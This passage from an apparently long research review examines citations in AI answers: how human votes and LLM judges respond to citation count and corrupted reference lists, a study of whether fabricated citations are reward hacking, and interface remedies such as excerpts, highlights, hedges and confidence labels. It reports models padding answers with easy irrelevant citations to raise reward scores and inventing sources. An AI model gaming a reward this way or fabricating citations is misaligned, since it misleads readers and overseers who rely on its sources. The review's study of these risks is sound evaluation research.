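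The benefit was larger on Search Arena than in SciArena's own analysis. Controls can't explain the difference, because both analyses used the simpler method. The task is a more likely reason. Search Arena's models each did their own searching, so a long list of citations could be a sign of a more thorough search. On SciArena, both models had the same papers, so a long list was a weaker sign of anything useful.

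Expertise may explain why only the scientists seemed to penalise irrelevant citations. A researcher can often tell from the names and year that a cited paper is on a different subject, while a member of the public usually can't tell from a link whether an unfamiliar website is relevant. But the scientists also asked different questions, and a different model labelled the citations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. A cleaner test would have experts and non-experts vote on the same answers.

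Voters on both sites could follow the citations, so access alone does not explain the difference. Scientists may have followed them more often because they were asking about research that mattered to their work. Neither analysis of the votes includes a count of how often people opened a source, so this explanation is untested.

### LLM judges without the sources

Because human votes are expensive, developers often use LLM judges instead. Zhao and colleagues tested how well such judges predict scientists' choices, using 2,000 SciArena votes with a clear winner. The best judge, o3, chose the same answer as the scientist 65.1% of the time. In a separate sample of 400 comparisons, a second expert from a similar field agreed with the first 82% of the time. The judges saw the question and the two answers, so they would have had difficulty predicting any preference that depended on the contents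 of a cited paper.

Hou and colleagues had four models judge the same comparisons as the human voters. Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 are general-purpose models, and Skywork-Critic is a reward model that gives its verdict in words. Hou and colleagues told the models to consider "appropriate use of citations", but the models couldn't open the sources.

On SciArena, all four judges favoured diverse sources by 5 to 7 points per standard deviation, compared with 1.8 for the scientists. Skywork-Critic penalised answers with more citations heavily (−12.8 points) and Llama did so slightly (−2.1), while Gemma and Qwen showed no clear preference. The three general-purpose models also favoured longer answers by 9 to 11 points, which the scientists did not. On ResearchQA, the judges penalised citations that didn't match the reference list nowhere near as much as humans did, even though the mismatch was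 visible in the text.

To test whether the judges cared about the validity of citations, the researchers then damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA comparison and left the rest of the answer unchanged. They did this in four ways:

- They replaced the years of publication with years in the future.
- They replaced the years with wrong years in the past.
- They shuffled the words in the titles.
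- They swapped the web addresses, so that titles no longer matched their links.

The first three changes made all four judges less likely to choose the damaged answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the addresses lowered the preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant only for Gemma and Skywork-Critic. But swapped addresses are the worst of these faults for a reader who wants to check a source, because the link opens a page that probably has nothing to do with the claim.

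All four judges penalised wrong past years more than future years, by 2.7 to 9.2 points, even though a future publication date is obviously impossible. The random past years may have made the sources look out of date. Among answers that a judge had preferred in both orders of presentation, wrong past years made the judge switch in at least one order 37% to 67% of the time, depending on the judge.

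The experiment shows that the appearance of the reference list affects the judges' choice. No human voters saw the damaged lists, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react. It also doesn't show how a judge would behave if it could open the cited pages. Hou and colleagues recommend letting judges do so and giving them clearer instructions about citation quality.

### What a reward model could learn

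A reward model can learn to favour answers with more citations even if voters were responding to length or thorough research. Hou and colleagues point out that LLM judges can likewise come to rely on a feature that didn't cause the votes.

Suppose two answers are equally good apart from their citations. Answer A has four citations, each supporting the claim it is attached to, so its citation precision is 100%. Answer B has the same four and six irrelevant ones, so its precision is 40%. A reward model trained on public votes might learn that every citation adds 0.05 to the score. It would then score B 0.30 higher, despite B's lower precision, and predict that B wins 57% of votes. A reward model trained on scientists' votes might learn that supporting citations add 0.05 and irrelevant ones subtract 0.05. It would then score A 0.30 higher and predict that A wins 57% of votes.

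As in the food supplement example, always picking the draft with the highest score would magnify even a slight preference. The system could also raise its scores by adding whichever citations are easiest to find, and irrelevant citations are usually easier to find than supporting ones.

Even careful votes might not prevent this. A reward model given only the answer and its reference list cannot directly check whether a citation supports its claim. If half the extra citations in its training data were supporting and half were irrelevant, the scientists' likes and dislikes would cancel out, and the model would learn that extra citations make no difference. To learn to tell supporting citations from irrelevant ones, it needs some of the source text, as GopherCite's reward model had, or a separate label for whether each citation supports its claim.

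Not every reward model learns to favour more citations. Skywork-Critic penalised them more than any other judge in the study. What a reward model learns depends on its training data, which developers of commercial systems rarely publish.

### Whether training has had this effect

If people vote for answers because they look well supported, training on those votes might produce a model that gives more citations while supporting its claims less well. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of this in models that wrote citations from memory. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to represent.

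The study compared three open models at four stages of training. The base version had only learned to predict text. The next had trained on example answers, the third on preferences between answers, and the last had gone through any remaining steps before release. Each version answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine, with four prompts. Software and an LLM judge checked whether the cited works existed and, in some cases, whether they supported the claims.

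| Model | Base | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.89 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.09 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 1.31 |

The table shows that the average number of citations per answer rose by more than half during preference training in all three models. But most of the rise in fabricated citations came earlier, when the models trained on example answers, and the rate then levelled off. This suggests that preference training wasn't the main cause of the fabricated citations.

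The fabrication measure also depends on how much a model cites. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if at least one of its citations was, so an answer with more citations had more chances to be counted. The base versions scored well partly because they rarely cited anything. Only 5.3% of answers from OLMo 2's base version had a citation, compared with 76% for the final version.

For the trained versions, asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. A prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources produced a lower rate, so length alone wasn't responsible. But a model trained to follow instructions will also tend to supply two citations when asked, whether or not it has suitable works to cite.

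In another experiment in the study, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model using only surface features of the citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It preferred the trained versions' output 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. This shows that an evaluator who counts citations without checking them would favour these models, but not that such an evaluator caused them to fabricate, because the study didn't change the reward during training. Naboulsi's answer to the question in the title is "possibly, but not proven".

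None of these studies trained a model on votes about cited answers and then measured whether its citations became less accurate. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on votes about the same answers, one on votes from people who had checked the sources and the other on votes from people who hadn't, and then comparing the copies' citation recall and precision. GopherCite is the nearest existing case. Its results improved with training, but its raters had separately judged whether the sources supported the answers.

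### Where people want citations

Votes on whole answers also reveal little about which sentences need a citation. For *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) took Wikipedia sentences that editors had marked for faults such as vagueness, bias or jargon, and sorted them into eight categories. They showed people two sentences from different categories and asked which one should have a citation. After removing pairs with broken sentences, they had 2,596 choices from 402 annotators.

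People most often wanted citations for medical claims. They chose these over every other category, from 57% of the time against sentences with jargon to 76% against vague ones. The selection of sentences probably exaggerated this preference, because Wikipedia's editors had marked all the medical sentences as needing a citation but had marked most of the others for different faults.

The researchers gave the same choices to 11 language models. The best, from DeepSeek, agreed with people 62.7% of the time, and the smallest was no better than chance. Models tended to choose sentences that editors had marked "citation needed" more often than people did, perhaps because that label is common in the Wikipedia text they learn from. Llama 70B chose them 75% of the time, compared with 59% for people.

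People chose sentences with numbers for citation 62% of the time. The models chose them less often, although the gap was very small for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Mistral Small had the largest gap, choosing them 48% of the time. Most models also chose sentences with people's names less often than people did. But people chose those only 52% of the time, so there is little sign that they want citations for names in particular.

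An agreement rate of 63% may be better than it looks. Only one person judged each pair, so the study can't measure how often two people would agree. Annotators split almost evenly in many categories, which suggests that people often disagree about where a citation belongs. If two people agreed on only 70% of pairs, for instance, the best models would already be close to the limit.

Ando and Harada then trained five of the models on about half of the pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that adjusts a model to favour the preferred option in each pair. On the remaining pairs, agreement with people rose by 9% to 12% in relative terms for three models and fell slightly for the other two. The smallest Llama model, for example, improved by 11.8%, from about 50% agreement to 56%. With 1,288 test pairs, the three increases are larger than chance would normally produce, but chance could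 explain the two decreases.

The training therefore made some models better at predicting which of two sentences people would want a source for. The models didn't have to write an answer or find a source, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would cite better in practice. A model could learn that a claim about a drug's dosage needs a citation and still attach a page that gives a different dose.

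## Ways to make checking easier, and whether they work

To check a citation, a person has to decide which claim to check, find the relevant passage in the source, compare the passage with the claim, and consider whether the source is reliable. Flags and warnings help people choose which claim to check, quoted passages and exact links make the relevant passage easier to find, and a verdict from a second model replaces the person's own comparison. Few remedies help people judge whether the source is reliable.

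### Passages and verdicts beside the claim

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users and showed them several designs for displaying sources. The users tended to prefer excerpts from the source to bare links, because an excerpt showed which part of the page the answer relied on, so they didn't have to look for it. Worledge and colleagues found that annotators checked quoted sentences faster than paraphrased ones, which suggests that excerpts do save effort.

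Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested whether passages also help people catch errors. They asked 162 US adults to judge 15 answers about details such as where a study took place or what it found, based on three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were plausible errors that the researchers had told a language model to write. A third of the participants checked the answers against the full article, a third checked them against the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the rest saw only an explanation written by a language model.

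| Evidence shown | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7 | 26 | 9 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1 | 19 | 16 |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8 | 60 | 2 |

The last two columns follow from the paper's averages if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong:

wrong answers accepted = (share of all answers accepted − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

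Participants who saw explanations accepted 86.5% of all answers, so they accepted about 60% of the wrong ones ((0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6).

The paragraphs cut the time for a correct judgement by 28% without a significant loss of accuracy, but they also led participants to reject more correct answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that participants rejected an answer when the paragraphs didn't contain enough information to confirm it.

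The explanations were quickest to use, and overall accuracy with them was not significantly lower. But overall accuracy was misleading because most answers were right. Participants who accepted nearly everything scored well on the correct answers but missed three in five errors. The explanations also raised trust in the system that produced the answers, from 4.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

This was a harsh test of verdicts, though. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Even so, it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. A model with neutral instructions might mislead people less often.

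The researchers also excluded articles for which participants had hardly opened the evidence. The trial therefore shows how well passages work for people who read them, but not how many ordinary readers would read them.

A quotation can match its source word for word and still mislead if it leaves out a caveat from the next paragraph, so it is safer with a link to the surrounding text. The trial offers some evidence that this context matters. For lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article, participants were most accurate with the full text, although its advantage over the paragraphs could be due to chance.

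### Links to the exact passage

An ordinary citation opens the top of a page and leaves the reader to find the relevant sentence. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface for scientific answers that removes this step. When the reader clicks a sentence, the software splits it into separate claims. Selecting a claim brings up excerpts that support or contradict it, drawn from all the papers the answer cites. A button opens the paper at the highlighted passage. If the passage relies on another paper, the reader can often expand it to see excerpts from that paper.

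Fifteen graduate and medical students spent ten minutes reviewing the evidence for one claim with this interface, and ten minutes on another claim with ChatDOC, a tool for asking questions about papers. After each task they rewrote the claim from memory, and a doctoral student who didn't know which tool they had used graded the result. The average grade was 4.00 with the interface and 2.87 with ChatDOC, a gap larger than the typical spread between participants. The claims rewritten after using the interface were also more faithful to the evidence.

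ChatDOC could also open a source at the relevant passage, so exact links alone can't explain the gap. Sorting the evidence may have mattered more. One participant said that with ChatDOC they had to think of questions that would bring up opposing evidence, while the new interface showed both sides. The new interface is a partial exception to the rule that remedies don't help people judge a source, because readers can see when other cited papers disagree with it. But the participants were told to review the evidence and had ten minutes for a single claim, and few readers would spend that long.

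*HoT* (2025) describes a trial that varied only whether phrases were highlighted. The highlights link facts in an answer to the same facts in the question, rather than to a web page. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension problems. Some students saw answers with highlights, and others saw answers from the same set without them.

Highlights cut the average time per answer from 62 seconds to 47. With highlights, students recognised right answers slightly more often (84.5% vs 78.8%) but caught wrong answers much less often (54.8% vs 72.2%). Results varied widely between students, and the gain on right answers could easily be chance. The loss on wrong answers is less likely to be.

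If both differences are real, highlights improve overall accuracy only when more than about 75% of answers are right. Even then, people miss more errors. If 10 out of 100 answers are wrong, students would accept about 4.5 of those 10 with highlights and 2.8 without. An answer whose facts visibly match the question can still have a reasoning mistake, and the highlights seem to have made people less likely to look for one.

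### A search tool that got the car wrong

A tool can mark the claims that most need checking, instead of helping people compare a claim with its source. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. One measured how much people rely on wrong answers, and the other tested whether coloured marks help.

In the first, 90 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played the owner of an urban delivery service. In each of five tasks, they chose between two SUVs by working out which had more cargo space for its length. Some had an ordinary search engine that returned links, while the others had a tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose without showing sources. Everyone could make up to ten searches per task.

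The tool was reliable on the first four tasks, and its users chose correctly about 95% of the time, compared with 92% for the search engine's users. They also took less time, about 1.6 minutes per task instead of 3.4. On the fifth task, the tool tended to give the 2020 Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car look smaller. Only 47% of the tool's users chose correctly on this task, compared with 93% of the search engine's users.

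The tool's users almost always chose the car its answers implied. Of the 51 users, 30 asked a single question, and 23 of those got a wrong answer and chose the wrong car. Another ten asked two questions, and four of them also got a wrong answer and chose the wrong car. The 11 who asked four or more questions all got accurate answers and chose correctly. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked again about a particular car or measurement.

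The workers also didn't seem to notice the errors. They found the tool as reliable as the search engine's users found the search engine, and they enjoyed using it more (4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10).

For the second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues recruited 120 workers and gave all of them an AI tool. They used the older GPT-3 because its output included the probability it had assigned to each piece of text. One group saw measurements coloured red if that probability was 50% or less and green if it was higher. Another group saw only the red, and a third saw plain text.

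All three groups did well on two easy tasks. On the hard third task, 26% chose correctly with plain text, 58% with red and green marks, and 53% with red marks alone, so the green marks added little, if anything.

The improvement came mainly from people asking follow-up questions. Among workers with coloured text who began by asking the tool to compare the two cars directly, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question on the second task, when the tool's answer was right, and 15 of 31 did on the third, when it was wrong. Of the 19 workers with plain text who began the same way, only two followed up in either task, and all 19 chose the wrong car on the third.

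These are large effects, but the experiment gave the flags two advantages. The researchers set up the third task so that the tool's first answer was likely to be wrong and to contain low-confidence numbers. They also gave the tool correct measurements for every later question, so a worker who asked again would get the right figures. In ordinary use, a chatbot that is asked again may repeat its mistake. Even with these advantages, more than 40% of the workers who saw coloured text chose the wrong car.

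### Errors without a flag

Outside such an experiment, flagging software will miss some errors and flag some correct claims. Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, and the software flags 6 of the wrong claims and 9 of the correct ones. Someone who would have checked 10 claims at random, finding one error on average, will find six if they check the 15 flagged claims instead. But an editor who would have checked all 100 claims will miss four errors if they check only the flagged ones.

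*SpanUQ* (2026), a paper on estimating uncertainty for parts of an answer, warns that readers may assume the software has checked the unmarked text, although it hasn't. The paper also explains that errors the model repeats are the most likely to go unmarked. One common way to estimate uncertainty is to have the model answer several times and see whether a claim changes, so if the model gives the same false date each time, the date will look certain.

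Marking text as reliable may also discourage people from checking it. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed took "high confidence" to mean that the system had already verified the answer, so they wouldn't need to.

Kim and colleagues suggest that software could also highlight contradictions within an answer's explanation. In their 2025 experiment on sources, people relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Highlighting contradictions wouldn't help with a wrong answer that is consistent throughout.

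Flagging low-confidence claims can also miss claims that the cited page doesn't support. A model may have high confidence in a fact it learned in training but cite a page that doesn't mention it. Flagging unsupported claims would require a checker that reads the page, and automated checkers disagree with people fairly often.

Even an accurate "supported" label doesn't show how the source supports the claim. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) points out that "supported" covers quotations, paraphrases and deductions, some of which need an extra assumption. For example, "The cat sat on the mat" supports the claim that an animal sat on the mat only if we assume that a cat is an animal. That assumption is harmless, but one about a drug's effect on a different group of patients might not be. A label that named the kind of support would show readers which claims to check more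 carefully.

### Warnings in words and labels

A chatbot can also express doubt within its answer. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. All four groups could search the web, and three also saw AI answers with links. These answers were based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot and were wrong half of the time.

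One of these groups saw only answers without hedges. In another, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In the last, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong.

First-person hedges raised the share of correct answers to 72.8%, from 63.9% in the group that saw only plain answers. Impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, but that increase could be due to chance. People without AI did at least as well as any group, at 74.2%, and took less time, which is less surprising given how often the AI was wrong.

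An exploratory analysis separated the questions the AI answered correctly from those it got wrong. The table shows how often participants were correct in each group.

| What participants saw | AI right (%) | AI wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9 | 64.7 |
| AI, no hedges in any answer | 88.5 | 33.0 |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2 | 43.6 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2 | 52.0 |
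| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8 | 32.8 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1 | 48.0 |

Both kinds of hedge helped people reject wrong answers, but they also made people more likely to reject right ones, by 3 percentage points for first-person hedges and nearly 12 for impersonal ones. Warren and colleagues cite a study of highlighting that found the same trade-off.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it were wrong 10% of the time and the hedges still fell at random, a first-person hedge would change accuracy by

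0.1 × 8.4 − 0.9 × 3.0 ≈ −1.9 percentage points

and an impersonal one by about −9 points. A system that is usually right therefore needs hedges that fall mostly on its errors.

The table also offers weak reassurance about the worry that unmarked text looks safe. If hedges on some answers had made people trust the rest too much, the groups that saw hedges should have caught fewer errors in the plain answers than the group that saw none. Instead, the impersonal group did about the same (32.8%, compared with 33.0%) and the first-person group did better. The reassurance is weak because the figures come from separate statistical models and only four wrong answers. Readers who see red marks on a few numbers in a long report may also react differently.

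Participants clicked on a link to a cited page for roughly a third of the answers, whether or not their group saw hedges. But the group that saw first-person hedges reported searching the web more often for hedged answers than for plain ones (34.1%, compared with 23.0%).

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25. Li and Aral likewise found that highlighting uncertainty lowered trust in AI search. Lower trust is useful when an answer is wrong, but companies may not want to add a warning that drives users away.

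Labels such as "high confidence" take less reading than a hedge, but people may follow them blindly. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, and the confidence labels were unrelated to whether an answer was right. Participants rated answers with high-confidence labels 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those with low-confidence labels 3.62. They also rated right answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the arbitrary labels affected ratings about as much as actual correctness did.

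In the same experiment, icons showing that an answer had sources made little difference. Participants couldn't open those sources, so the experiment tested only the effect of seeing the icons.

### Giving raters the evidence

A rater who gives one overall vote can skip the sources undetected. Asking for separate scores on source support and usefulness makes checking part of the task, as it was for GopherCite's raters, but doesn't reduce the work involved.

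Giving raters retrieved passages instead of full articles could reduce checking time. The participants in Irons and colleagues' trial were in effect raters, since they were paid to judge answers. GPT-5 deep research reports contain 142 statements on average. At the participants' speed, checking every statement in a report of that length would take about 108 minutes with full articles and 78 minutes with passages. Web sources are often longer than the articles in the trial, so the real times could be higher. Even with passages, most projects would have time to check only a sample of statements.

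Explanations from a model would cut the total time to an hour, but they would also cause the raters to miss many errors. A tool for raters should therefore show the evidence and leave the decision to them, at least until its verdicts are known to be accurate.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested LLM judges that could check answers with outside tools before choosing between them. The tools often improved the judges' choices on long factual answers and especially on advanced coding. Results for advanced mathematics were mixed, and the tools added cost and complexity.

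Checking a claim against outside evidence can show that it is true without showing that the cited page supports it. A judge needs the text of the cited page to assess the citation, and the judges in Hou and colleagues' experiment did not have it.

### Rewarding each citation

Developers can also build the check into training by giving a model a higher score when its citations support its claims. A single score for a whole answer doesn't identify which citation was at fault. Huang and colleagues (2024) instead used rewards that scored each citation separately.

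A simple version of such a reward applies the audit measures to one sentence:

support reward = citation recall + citation precision

Suppose a model writes that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 and is 1,149 metres long. It cites a page with the opening date, a page with the length and a ferry timetable. The first two pages together support the whole sentence, so recall is 1. Two of the three citations contribute to that support, so precision is 2/3 and the reward is 1.67.

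If the model drops the timetable, the reward rises to 2. If it instead drops the page that gives the length, the remaining pages no longer support the whole sentence, so recall falls to 0, the page with the date no longer counts, and the reward is 0. This encourages the model to keep the two useful citations and remove the unnecessary one.

Training also needs a reward for usefulness, and the balance between the two matters:

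total reward = usefulness + w × support reward

If w, the weight on support, is 0.1, a draft that scores 3 for usefulness but has no support beats one that scores 2.5 with full support, by 3 to 2.7. Raising w to 0.5 makes the supported draft win by 3.5 to 3. If w is too high, the model may learn just to copy sentences from its sources. GopherCite's gains suggest that training on judgements of support can work.

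If the checker that calculates the reward is too lenient, as Hwang and colleagues' judge was, training would favour the kinds of unsupported claims that the checker tends to miss.

Even a perfect checker would reward errors copied from a bad source. If the page that gives the bridge's length misprints it as 1,194 metres, a sentence that repeats the misprint gets the full reward of 2, while one with the correct length and the same two citations gets 0.
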